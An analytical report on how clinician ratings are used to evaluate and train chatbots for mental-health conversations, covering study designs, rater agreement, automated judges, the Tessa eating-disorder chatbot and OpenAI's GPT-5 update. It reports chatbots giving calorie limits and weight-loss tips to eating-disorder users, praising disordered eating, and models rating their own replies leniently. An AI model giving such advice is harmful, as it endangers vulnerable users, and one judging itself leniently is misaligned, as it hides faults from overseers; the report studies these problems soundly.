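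Judd and colleagues controlled the conversations more tightly. They wrote statements that each expressed one risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness or a diagnosis of depression, and arranged them in different orders for five fictional clients. The therapists put each statement into their own words, so that "You recently lost your job" became "I just got fired", and were told not to react to anything the chatbot wrote. Every conversation therefore covered the same risk factors, but the therapists ignored all the chatbot's questions.

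Real messages contain muddle and detail that researchers would be unlikely to invent. Li and colleagues used 100 questions that people had posted before 2022 on CounselChat, a public forum where therapists answer. But researchers can't make a real post more severe while holding everything else constant, and a public post and its answers may have been in a chatbot's training data.

Weilnhammer and colleagues had a language model play users with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan. They told the model to look for replies that would count as safety failures. This finds weaknesses efficiently, but the resulting failure rates do not estimate how often ordinary users encounter these weaknesses. Ten of Li and colleagues' clinicians did similar work by hand, writing 120 questions, each meant to provoke a particular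 mistake, such as recommending a specific medicine.

### A message, a reply or a whole conversation

Clinicians can grade the user's message without seeing any reply. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, a 2025 article in *Psychiatric Services*, McBain and colleagues had 13 clinicians grade the risk of 30 questions about suicide. Researchers can reuse such grades for every new chatbot, whereas ratings of replies go out of date as soon as the replies change. But a model can learn only when to be careful from these grades. They don't distinguish a chatbot that declines to answer and asks what has happened from one that declines and ends the conversation.

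In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues first had four experts label 206 messages as one of six kinds of crisis or as no crisis. The language model that agreed with the experts best then labelled another 2,046 messages. In a separate step, experts rated a sample of chatbot replies.

Weilnhammer and colleagues showed each doctor a single user message and the reply that followed it. Rating this way is quick, and each score applies to one reply, so training can reward or penalise that reply directly. But the doctors could not take the earlier conversation into account. "I'm always here for you" may be kind the first time but harmful to someone who has stopped seeing friends and talks to the chatbot every night.

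Some failures show up only in a whole conversation. In one of Mock and colleagues' transcripts, a simulated 16-year-old has nightmares about an aunt's violence and asks Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether this is post-traumatic stress disorder. The model at first declines to diagnose, and a rater who saw only that answer would have passed it. After the teenager asks several more times, the model replies that the disorder, or something very close to it, is likely.

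A developer can't tell from a verdict on a whole conversation which of up to 20 replies to change, so Mock and colleagues had clinicians cite the relevant turns. An experiment by Weilnhammer and colleagues suggests this is worth the effort. They replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The next five replies were on average 0.41 points less concerning on a ten-point scale than in the unchanged version, which means that one bad reply makes later ones slightly worse.

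Long conversations also make it harder to tell why a model's responses change. Judd and colleagues tested OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and found it about a sixth as likely to invite further discussion on the seventh turn as on the first. They describe this as withdrawal from a user who discloses more and more risk. But each new turn added a risk factor, so the length of the conversation could explain the decline equally well. The model may also have stopped inviting further discussion because the user never took up its invitations.

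### Scores, comparisons, rubric items and model answers

Preference models usually learn from comparisons, which a developer can derive from scores if the same clinician has scored several replies to the same message. Each of Li and colleagues' 100 professionals scored four replies to each of five questions. Four replies form six pairs, so the study contains 3,000 comparisons, less any ties. Converting scores to comparisons discards how far apart two replies scored, but it also removes the effect of some clinicians being stricter than others. Weilnhammer and colleagues showed only one reply to each message, so their ratings can't be converted this way. They adjusted for strictness by subtracting each doctor's average score before measuring agreement.

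Scores and comparisons alone don't show what was wrong with a reply, so a developer can't tell from them what to correct. Li and colleagues had their professionals copy out the offending passages and give reasons, and the median professional wrote about 577 words. The researchers grouped these reasons into categories, had GPT-4.1 label low-rated replies with them, and found that the models failed in different ways. Two thirds of the low-rated replies from Llama 3.3 overgeneralised or assumed too much. The most common fault in low-rated replies from GPT-4, found in about half of them, was feedback that was unclear or hard to act on.

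Rubric items specify what a good response should do. Judd and colleagues' therapists marked five behaviours as present or absent: naming the risk, showing empathy, encouraging the user to seek support, giving a specific resource and inviting further discussion. Mock and colleagues used 22 criteria, most of which a chatbot could pass, partly pass or fail. Scoring the criteria separately showed that failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15% when the researchers told the chatbots that the user was a teenager and gave them safety instructions, but that the chatbots still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases.

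An item is useless for training if nearly every reply gets the same mark. This happened in Judd and colleagues' study, where the therapists found empathy in almost every reply. Marking a behaviour as present also gives little information about how well the chatbot did it. The reply to "I just got fired" was marked as showing empathy, but it offered one sentence of sympathy followed by eight tips, most of them about finding another job or managing money.

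Clinicians could instead write example answers for the assistant to imitate, but these may not be good enough. Li and colleagues asked professionals to rate the most upvoted therapist answer to each CounselChat question, without telling them its source. These answers averaged 2.60 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 4.29 for Llama 3.3's. Therapists may write forum answers in a hurry, so answers written for training might be better. Still, the result suggests that a developer should have other clinicians rate example answers before using them. Mock and colleagues' form is a compromise in which clinicians list what a good reply must contain and leave the wording to the model.

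### Practice and blinding

Pilot rounds can show which questions clinicians have trouble answering. Li and colleagues ran three with eight participants, who sometimes hesitated over whether a reply gave medical advice or was factually accurate. The researchers added an "I am not sure" option to those two questions so that nobody had to guess.

Mock and colleagues revised their rubric over 11 rounds of review. Their clinicians found it hard to separate a partial failure from a complete one, and they disagreed about how much a chatbot should ask about risk, since asking too much could give the user new worries. Discussion reduced the differences in their ratings but did not eliminate them. The danger is that a group can settle on a convention just to be consistent, and a model trained on its labels will learn that convention as if it were clinical knowledge.

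Blinding keeps raters' opinions of a company or of AI out of their ratings. Weilnhammer and colleagues hid which chatbot had written each reply. Li and colleagues also did not tell their professionals that any of the replies came from an AI. This is fair for rating how empathetic a text is, but it works less well for flagging medical advice, which they defined as guidance that only a licensed professional should give. Raters can't decide whether advice is unauthorised without knowing who gave it, and the professionals flagged the therapists' answers more often (17%) than those of any of the three models.

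Raters also need to be blind to one another's ratings and to any automated scores. Mock and colleagues' clinicians recorded their own ratings before they saw the automated judge's result and said whether they agreed with it. The researchers measured agreement using only the initial ratings, since clinicians could have deferred to the judge once they had seen its result.

### Combining several clinicians' ratings

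With a fixed number of clinician hours, a researcher can have many replies rated once or fewer replies rated several times.

| | Raters | What they rated | Ratings of each item | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judd and colleagues | 43 therapists and trainees | 829 replies | 1 | Five behaviours, present or absent |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 27 doctors | 375 pairs of message and reply | 1 to 3 | Concern, from 1 to 10 |
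| Mock and colleagues | 10 clinicians | 30 conversations | 3 | 22 criteria: not applicable, met, partly met or missed |
| Li and colleagues | 100 professionals | 400 replies | 5 | Scores on several qualities, with reasons |

Single ratings cover more ground, but they mix up the reply with the person who judged it. Judd and colleagues tried to separate the two statistically. If $\phi_{ijk}$ is the probability that therapist $k$ marks a behaviour as present in reply $i$ to statement $j$, their model is

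$$\log\frac{\phi_{ijk}}{1-\phi_{ijk}} = \theta_0 + s_j + p_k + \beta \cdot \text{risk factor} + \gamma \cdot \text{turn}$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the baseline, $s_j$ is the effect of the statement, and $p_k$ is the therapist's tendency to mark the behaviour. The therapists accounted for more of the remaining variation than the statements did. But each therapist also wrote the messages that produced the replies, so the model can't separate a therapist's strictness from the effect of their wording on the replies. A second rating of even some of the replies would have helped.

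Mock and colleagues took the majority vote of three clinicians, who assessed 658 combinations of a conversation and a criterion. At least two clinicians agreed on 612 of these. On the other 46 (7%), all three gave different answers, and the researchers left these out when they evaluated the automated judge. Leaving them out is reasonable, but they are also likely to be the cases in which a model most needs guidance.

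Recording only the result of a vote also loses information that a preference model could use. Suppose four of five clinicians prefer reply A to reply B. If the developer records only that A won, training always favours a larger lead for A, meaning a larger difference between the model's scores for the two replies. If the developer records that 80% preferred A, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a target lead of $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39 points, so the model learns that clinicians leaned towards A without treating A as certainly right.

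Neither method protects a minority view that identifies something important. If the fifth clinician is the only one who treats eating disorders and has seen a risk the others missed, a developer should want to know why that clinician disagreed before counting the votes. Developers can learn this from written reasons like those Li and colleagues collected.

### Handing the rubric to an automated judge

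In Mock and colleagues' study, clinicians read 30 conversations, and a language model then scored 32,555. The model received a full transcript and one criterion at a time. It classified whether the criterion applied, rated how the chatbot had handled it, and cited the messages that supported the rating. If more than one rating fitted, it had to give the worst. Ratings like these could replace or supplement a preference model's score in training.

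The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge because it matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of the 612 cases, against 89% for GPT-6.1 Sol. However, most of those cases were easy because the criterion did not apply. On the 58 cases where the judge and the majority both rated the chatbot's handling, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.66, just below the conventional minimum of 0.67. Those cases were spread across 22 criteria, an average of fewer than three each. The study therefore cannot show how accurate the judge is on indirect suicide risk, where it reported many failures.

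Weilnhammer and colleagues compared their judge with doctors who rated the same replies. The judge's scores correlated with an individual doctor's at 0.49, while two doctors' scores correlated at 0.41, and the researchers concluded that the judge was at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement. A single doctor's ratings contain a lot of personal variation that no judge could predict, which limits how high the judge's correlation can be. Suppose each rating consists of a view that doctors share plus random individual differences. If two doctors correlate at 0.41, a judge that reproduced the shared view perfectly would correlate with one doctor at only $\sqrt{0.41}$, or 0.64. The judge's 0.49 then corresponds to a correlation of about $0.49/0.64 = 0.77$ with the shared view.

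That estimate is probably too high for everyday use. Weilnhammer and colleagues chose the 375 pairs so that every score from 1 to 10 was about equally common, and replies that range from excellent to dreadful are easier to rank than replies that are mostly acceptable. The doctors who formed the shared view also did not report training in psychiatry. Weilnhammer, who is a psychiatrist, scored 270 whole conversations, and his scores agreed well with the judge's (an ICC of 0.73), but he had helped to choose the risks the researchers analysed.

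In the MentalAlign-70k data set, Badawi and colleagues compare four automated judges with the three experts on seven qualities. The judges gave higher scores than the experts throughout. They were reliable on guidance and informativeness, less precise on empathy, and sometimes unreliable on safety and relevance. The researchers distinguish consistency, meaning that a judge ranks replies in the same order as the experts, from absolute agreement, meaning that it also gives the same scores. Consistency is enough for training a model on comparisons between replies.

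But Badawi and colleagues calculated both measures from each chatbot's average over 1,000 conversations. If a judge's random error on a single reply has a standard deviation of one point, the error in the average is about 0.03 points. A judge could therefore rank the chatbots correctly while often being wrong about individual replies, and training depends on individual replies. Averaging also left only nine chatbots to compare at a time, so some 95% confidence intervals were as wide as 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

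Li and colleagues found a more serious weakness in their automated judges, which gave nearly every reply the lowest possible toxicity score, including replies that professionals had flagged as harmful. Most of the judges caught none of the sentences that at least two professionals had marked as toxic or factually wrong. Unlike leniency, this failure does not cancel out when replies are compared. If a harmful reply and a safe one get the same toxicity score, the scores give the model no training signal to avoid the harmful one. Newer models have since surpassed those used as judges in 2025, so the failure may be less common now, but a developer would have to test for it.

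Some of Li and colleagues' evidence against automated judges is weaker than the rest. They stress that the judges ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro above GPT-4, while the professionals ranked it last of the three models. But the professionals' average scores for Gemini and GPT-4 were almost tied, at 3.26 and 3.28.

They nevertheless used GPT-4.1 to check 3,240 replies to the questions that clinicians had designed to provoke mistakes. One professional checked 96 of its decisions and agreed with 72.9%. If the professional and GPT-4.1 had each found the mistake in half of the replies, kappa would be only about 0.46. With this much error, a gap of a few percentage points between two models would mean little, but large differences are probably real. For example, GPT-4.1 flagged GPT-5 for recommending specific medicines in 97% of its replies to the relevant questions, against 25% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

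The choice of statistic can also make a judge look better than it is. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues selected their judge of replies partly by how often its score was within one point of the experts' on a five-point scale. Two raters picking scores at random would be that close 52% of the time.

Finally, developers should be wary of using a model to judge its own replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues had four models score the same conversations and found that each rated its own replies more leniently than the others did. The models did not generally favour other models from the same company. An assistant trained on its own ratings could therefore keep the faults it fails to detect.

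### Pay and strain

Weilnhammer and colleagues paid their doctors $65 a session, or about $177 an hour at the median session length of 22 minutes. The 31 sessions cost roughly $2,000, or a little over $4 a rating. At that price, three ratings for each of the 6,329 replies in the full study would cost about $78,000 and take around 435 hours. A large AI company could easily afford this once, but it would need new ratings for each new model. Asking for reasons makes the work slower. Li and colleagues' professionals took a median of 82 minutes over 20 replies, about three times as long per reply as the doctors.

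There is much less evidence on how the reading affects clinicians. They may cope better than crowd raters because it resembles their usual work, or worse because it adds to that work. Some studies limit exposure in practice. Weilnhammer and colleagues put at most 18 exchanges in a session, and Judd and colleagues had staff guide participants through sessions of about 90 minutes. Li and colleagues limited the number of replies per question, but the reason they gave was fatigue, not distress.

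All three studies had little formal protection. Ethics boards classed Judd and colleagues' and Li and colleagues' work as exempt. Microsoft AI funded the doctors' ratings for Weilnhammer and colleagues as part of its product development, which did not count as research on human subjects. Automated judges spare clinicians most of this reading. But if the judges overlook harmful replies, as they did in Li and colleagues' study, clinicians will still have to read those replies.

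## Why did an eating-disorder chatbot written by specialists give dieting advice?

The clinicians in these studies judged replies that a model had already produced. A team of American eating-disorder researchers was more cautious with a chatbot called Tessa, and wrote its replies in advance so that users would receive only text that specialists had approved. Yet in May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the American charity that offered Tessa on its website, had to withdraw it because it had given weight-loss advice.

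### A course made of prewritten replies

Tessa grew out of Student Bodies, an online prevention course based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The course worked better with a human moderator, but The Hospitalist (2022) reported that moderators spent more than 45 minutes with participants, which made the course hard to offer widely. The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and her team, with funding from NEDA, therefore turned it into a chatbot on the platform of X2AI, a company later renamed Cass. Tessa led women aged 18 to 30 through an introduction and eight conversations about subjects such as media images of thinness, critical comments and exercise.

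The team tested Tessa in a randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). Of 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, 352 used Tessa and 348 went on a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape fell more in the Tessa group, by 0.20 standard deviations at three months and 0.19 at six months, which are small effects. The odds of remaining free of an eating disorder at six months were about twice as high with Tessa (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). Tessa made no difference to how far women had adopted thinness as an ideal, or to depression or anxiety. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist who sits on NEDA's research council, told The Hospitalist that comparison with a waiting list can't show whether Tessa works better than other programmes.

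*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how seven reviewers read 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. They found that a harmless reply could become harmful after an unexpected message. Tessa once asked for a small healthy-eating goal, and when a user answered that the goal was not to eat, it offered congratulations that the writer had presumably meant for a sensible goal. The team replaced the congratulations with thanks for thinking about the question, but admitted that the new reply still ignored what the user had said.

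Tessa contained some AI. Its software classified each message as positive, negative or unclear and selected a matching reply, and certain keywords triggered a crisis module. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was therefore never truly rule-based. But the software only selected from replies that people had written, so specialists could still read everything it might send.

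Chan and colleagues advised reviewing transcripts even after a chatbot is finished, because later changes can introduce new faults. They had seen a new reminder message leave some users unable to unsubscribe.

### How generated answers reached users

Fitzsimmons-Craft expected NEDA to launch Tessa in the week of 21 February 2022, for people whose screening questionnaire suggested they had an eating disorder or were at high risk of one. The programme had been intended for a narrower audience. When women screened positive for an eating disorder during development, the researchers referred them elsewhere.

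Later in 2022, Cass made what its founder, Michiel Rauws, calls a "systems upgrade". The upgrade included a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), so Tessa could now send users text that no specialist had read.

In October 2022, NEDA forwarded screenshots it had received from the head of another eating-disorder charity. They showed Tessa sorting snacks into healthy and unhealthy ones. Rauws says this wording was prewritten and did not involve generative AI, while Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team did not write it. Rauws also says NEDA reported an unsuitable AI-generated answer in early 2023. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said she did not know which incident he meant.

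Meanwhile, NEDA was closing its human helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had used the year before. KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* reports that managers told staff on 31 March 2023 that they would lose their jobs and that NEDA would move to Tessa. The staff's union had won certification four days earlier. NEDA denied that the closure was connected to unionization and cited rising demand, legal liability and long delays. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts. Thompson later said that NEDA had never meant to suggest that Tessa could offer the same human connection. After the announcement, Tessa's traffic rose by 600%, according to Yahoo Life's *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023), and some of the new users were probably looking for the helpline.

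Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa in late May. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders. It mentioned healthy eating habits, and when she asked for details, it gave her weight-loss tips, including a daily calorie limit. Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, reports that NEDA first posted that Maxwell's account was a lie, then deleted the post after she sent screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, tried Tessa and got similar replies. NEDA disabled Tessa on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots. CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* quotes NEDA's statement, in which it called the information potentially "harmful and unrelated to the program".

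NEDA and Cass disagree about who was responsible. Rauws says the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract, while Thompson says nobody told NEDA about it and NEDA would not have approved it. Both could be right if the contract allowed Cass to improve its software without asking first, but Michigan Public quotes the two executives and not the contract. After the withdrawal, Thompson still described Tessa to Yahoo Life as a closed system that gave a set reply to each input. That fits her claim that nobody told NEDA, but it also suggests that NEDA had no routine test that would have revealed the change.

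### The specialists had not approved the dieting advice

NEDA and Cass both say that the answers Maxwell received came from outside the approved set, and the specialists who saw them agreed that they were harmful. The case is therefore not evidence that expert judgement was wrong, though it is sometimes told as if specialists had approved the dieting advice. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* (Linardon, 2026), for example, describes Tessa as a rule-based chatbot and does not mention the upgrade.

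Coverage also failed, because the specialists had approved a limited list of replies and users began to receive others. So did change control, the checks that a change must pass before it reaches users. A specialist who asked Tessa a few dozen standard questions after each update would probably have noticed the problem, since Maxwell found it with so few. The snack advice is harder to classify. If Rauws is right that it was prewritten, either someone added it to the script without the specialists' approval or their review missed it.

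The case also doesn't show that expert ratings work for generated answers, because nobody had collected such ratings for Tessa. An assistant such as ChatGPT writes a new reply to almost every message, so experts have rated almost none of its replies. Its developer has to rely on the preference model to extend the experts' judgements to new text, and has to check that it still does so whenever the model changes.

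### The same advice can help one user and harm another

Maxwell said that Tessa's tips "might sound benign to the general listener". In *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates, including Maxwell and Fitzsimmons-Craft, and sorted the risks the interviewees described into seven categories. The first is generalised health advice, which may suit the public but worsen the illness of someone with an eating disorder.

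Written definitions of harm can leave out dieting advice. Winecoff and Klyman note that the first safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, counted eating-disorder content as harmful only if it encouraged intentional self-harm, and explicitly excluded dieting advice. A rater who applied that definition correctly would have rated much of what Tessa told Maxwell as harmless.

Even with a better definition, the rater often doesn't know who is asking. Someone who wants to lose weight before a wedding and someone relapsing into anorexia can send the same message. The person with anorexia may not say they are ill, or even believe it.

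A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let $q$ be the probability that the person who sent a message is vulnerable to an eating disorder. Suppose ordinary dieting advice brings a benefit $b$ to everyone else and does harm $c$ to a vulnerable person. On average the advice does more good than harm only if

$$(1-q)\,b > q\,c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q < \frac{b}{b+c}$$

If the harm is 20 times the benefit, the advice is justified only when $q$ is below 1/21, or just under 5%. The same reply could be right on a cooking website and wrong on NEDA's, where far more visitors are vulnerable.

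Two raters can therefore agree about what dieting advice does to each kind of person and still label it differently, because they imagine different users. A crowd rater may never think of a vulnerable user, while a specialist who sees patients all week may overestimate how many of an assistant's users are vulnerable. Clinical training helps a rater judge the harm and notice clues in the wording, but even a trained rater can't tell whether a user is vulnerable if the message contains no sign of it.

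Even with full knowledge of each user, the problem would remain if the developer recorded only which reply was better. Suppose that, of 100 people who send the same message, plain advice suits 95 and a more careful reply suits 5. A preference model given only the text would learn to score plain advice higher by $\ln(95/5)$, or about 2.9 points. But if plain advice harms each of the 5 people 20 times as much as it helps each of the 95, it brings 95 units of benefit and 100 of harm. The comparisons reflect how many people each reply suits, but not how badly it fails the rest. A developer could ask raters to score the severity of possible harm as well, or include candidate replies that would suit both groups, such as one that discusses regular meals without setting targets and asks about the reasons for the user's goal.

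### Models respond differently when they know more about the user

*Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which Fitzsimmons-Craft co-wrote, tested how much a model's advice depends on such facts. The researchers took 97 questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders and gave them to three open models (GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6). Each model received each question once alone and 16 times with a short invented profile of the user. Claude scored the replies on Winecoff and Klyman's seven risks, where 100% means low risk on all seven.

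Profiles that disclosed an eating disorder raised the scores by 10 to 14 points. Without any profile, high-risk replies were about twice as common, although the questions often contained slang from pro-anorexia communities that a specialist would recognise. The models almost never refused to answer. They gave safer replies to users whose profiles mentioned a low body mass index than to those with a high one. The gap was about 15 points for two models and 25 for Qwen. Differences by race and gender were mostly below five points. People of any size can have an eating disorder, so a model that relies on body size will miss many people who have one.

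A specialist in eating disorders checked some of Claude's scores and agreed with them well overall (a weighted kappa of 0.77). Claude gave a lower risk than the specialist in 18% of judgements and a higher one in 7%. But the specialist saw only the replies, while Claude also saw the questions. That may explain some of the disagreement, particularly on whether a reply leaves a stereotype in the question unchallenged, where kappa was only 0.54. The specialist also checked only replies to questions without profiles, so the gaps between kinds of user are based on Claude's scores alone. If Claude itself misses more of the risk to heavier users, the true gap is larger than the study found.

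### What specialists found when they rated replies directly

In *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026), a clinician who specialises in eating disorders rated 268 replies from three small open models. The models were replying to invented messages, each of which combined a neutral or risky context with an ordinary or restrictive request. Risky contexts disclosed an eating disorder or made a misleading claim, for instance that a doctor had approved the request. The table gives the share of replies containing advice the clinician rated unsafe.

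| Context | Request | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Ordinary | 4% | 32% | 30% |
| Neutral | Restrictive | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Risky | Ordinary | 91% | no advice given | 67% |
| Risky | Restrictive | 68% | 0% | 90% |

The problem of the unknown user is clearest in the first row, where the person mentioned no illness and asked an ordinary question, such as what to eat that day. The clinician still rated almost a third of the advice from two of the models as unsafe. That rating is reasonable if the person might have an eating disorder, but a crowd rater who pictured an average user could reasonably disagree. The samples are also small. Gemma's 32% is 7 of 22 replies, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 53%.

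Pucci and colleagues report that their only clinician rater, who is also an author of the paper, judged just 44.7% of the replies safe. Their breakdown implies that the clinician judged at least 52% of all 268 replies safe, so the lower figure probably leaves out refusals. Their automatic count of refusals also looks unreliable. It classed 46% of Qwen's replies to ordinary requests in risky contexts as full refusals, but the 23 such replies the clinician rated included none.

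The clinician rated every full refusal as safe, so the easiest way for a model trained on that label alone to score well would be to refuse. But one of the test messages came from a person with anorexia who asked whether they could eat butter, and a refusal might leave that person more afraid of food. Pucci and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians they consulted wanted replies to balance safety with empathy.

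Clinicians have also tested larger models in longer conversations. In May 2026 the company Mpathic published mPACT, a set of tests in which clinicians wrote the conversations and scored the replies. GeekWire reports that eating disorders were the weakest area for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, while GPT-5.2 gave supportive replies but was the most likely to provide harmful information. In one conversation, the user mentioned a clear sign of disordered eating as if it were a cooking tip, and the model praised it. Mpathic's co-founder Danielle Schlosser told Axios, in *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), that the models did fairly well when the risk was explicit. Axios also reports that leading AI companies pay Mpathic for advice on improving their models. Newer models have since replaced the ones Mpathic tested.

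Specialists give much better ratings when the message names the illness and the model doesn't have to work out that someone might be ill. In Yeşilkaya and colleagues' *A Comparative Evaluation of Three Large Language Models for Parent-Centered Questions*, two child psychiatrists assessed answers to 20 questions that parents ask about anorexia, without knowing which model had written them. Linardon's review puts the three models' accuracy at 88% to 92%. It also describes *Exploring Chatgpt as a digital social support tool for bulimia nervosa*, in which mental health professionals rated ChatGPT-4o's replies to 32 concerns about bulimia. The replies averaged 5.0 out of 5 for information and 4.3 for emotional support, but only 1.9 for practical help such as access to services. A third study tested a chatbot built to guide parents through family therapy for anorexia, and 92% of its answers to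 477 invented questions were clinically appropriate.

Models can sometimes recognise an eating disorder when a prompt asks them to. Linardon describes a study he did with Messer, in which ChatGPT-5.4 read a description of a person with a restrictive eating disorder whose weight was low, average or high. It recognised an eating disorder in 90% to 100% of its responses and always recommended specialist treatment. In earlier research with the same description, only 16% to 47% of clinicians recognised the disorder, and 17% to 35% recommended specialist treatment. A case description is clearer than a real message, and a model that can name a disorder when asked may still give dieting advice when it isn't asked to look for one. But like the SIRI-2 scores, the clinicians' results suggest that a licence alone doesn't qualify someone to label such messages.

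## What did AI developers do with clinicians in 2025 and 2026?

Academic researchers ran most of the studies described so far, and they tested chatbots that companies had already released. Developers can also use clinicians' judgements to train models, but they publish much less about how they do it. The most detailed public account from a large developer is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which describes an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model.

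### OpenAI's 170 clinicians

OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them, all psychiatrists, psychologists or primary care practitioners, helped with the update. Each did at least one of four tasks: writing ideal responses to messages about mental health, analysing the model's responses, rating the safety of responses from different models, or giving general advice. OpenAI doesn't say how many people did each task, so far fewer than 170 may have rated responses. The total also counts everyone equally, however much they did.

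OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the features of sensitive conversations and how the model should and shouldn't respond. OpenAI had outside experts review its definitions and policies, then used the guides to train the model and measure the result. A high score on OpenAI's automated tests therefore means that the model follows OpenAI's rules, and it reflects clinical judgement only as far as the experts influenced those rules.

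The guides cover three areas: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; self-harm and suicide; and emotional reliance on AI, which includes attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships. OpenAI gave no results for eating disorders or grief. The bereaved man's message might count as a possible sign of suicidal thoughts, but a request for diet tips from someone with anorexia would probably fall outside all three areas.

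OpenAI reported three kinds of results. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, on difficult conversations. An automated system scored the new model and the previous version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. OpenAI also estimated how much less often ChatGPT broke its rules in real use with the new model than with the version of GPT-5 released in August.

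| | Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Responses that followed OpenAI's rules, as scored automatically (previous GPT-5, then new GPT-5) | Estimated fall in rule-breaking responses in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe symptoms | 39% (n=677) | 27%, then 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (n=630) | 77%, then 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (n=507) | 50%, then 97% | about 80% |

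The estimates for real use depend on finding the relevant conversations, which are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector caught 99% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages, then out of 100,000 messages it would correctly flag about 50 and wrongly flag about 1,000. Only about one flagged message in 21 would contain these signs. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms, but it doesn't publish its detector's accuracy. Some of the measured improvement may therefore be in responses to people who were in no danger. The figure for suicide also includes the effect of other safeguards OpenAI introduced around the same time, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training.

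Even so, many people are affected. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In September 2026, it said ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users. If the share has stayed the same, about 1.5 million people have such conversations each week.

### Why the clinicians' figures and the automated scores can't be compared

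The clinicians' 39% is a relative fall in bad responses, whereas the automated system's 92% is the share of responses that were good, so the two can't be compared directly. Converting the automated scores into relative falls puts them on the same measure. Failures on severe symptoms went from 73% to 8%, a relative fall of 89%. The relative falls were 61% for suicide and 94% for emotional reliance.

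These falls are still not comparable with the clinicians' figures, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated system compared it with an earlier GPT-5. If both had applied the same standard to the same conversations, the new model would have failed 8% of the time on severe symptoms. Since that was 39% less than GPT-4o, GPT-4o would have failed about 13% of the time, yet the earlier GPT-5 failed 73% of the time. On emotional reliance, GPT-4o's implied failure rate is 5%, against 50% for the earlier GPT-5. The two are close only on suicide, at 19% and 23%.

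It would be surprising if GPT-4o had been that much safer than the model that replaced it. The difference may come from how OpenAI chose the test conversations. It picked ones that were likely to produce bad responses, but doesn't say which models it used to find them. If it picked conversations that the earlier GPT-5 had handled badly, that model would score poorly because of that choice, and almost any other model would look better.

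The clinicians may also have used a stricter standard than the automated system and rejected responses that followed OpenAI's rules. If so, they could still have disliked many of the new model's responses. After a 39% fall, they would still be rejecting about 30% of responses if they had rejected half of GPT-4o's, or about 12% if they had rejected a fifth. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the share of each model's responses that clinicians rejected.

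The clinicians' figures are also less precise than they look. OpenAI says the clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses, and the three sample sizes add up to 1,814, so each n presumably counts responses from all the models together. If half of the 677 came from each model, and clinicians rejected half of GPT-4o's, the 95% confidence interval for the 39% would run from about 26% to 50%. With samples of this size, the results don't clearly show that the model improved more on suicide than on severe symptoms.

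### What 71 to 77% agreement means

OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, and describes their reliability as "fair". It doesn't report how often they called a response desirable, which is needed to correct the agreement rate for chance.

Suppose two clinicians agree on 74% of responses. If each calls half of the responses desirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance:

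$$\kappa = \frac{0.74 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.48$$

If each calls three quarters desirable, chance agreement is $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.74 - 0.625}{1 - 0.625} \approx 0.31$$

If each rater calls 85% of responses desirable, chance agreement is 74.5% and kappa is slightly below zero. The same percentage agreement could therefore come from moderately consistent raters or from raters who do no better than chance. On a widely used scale for kappa, "fair" means 0.21 to 0.40 and "moderate" means 0.41 to 0.60. If OpenAI had that scale in mind, the lower value of 0.31 is closer to the true kappa, but OpenAI doesn't say which scale or statistic it used.

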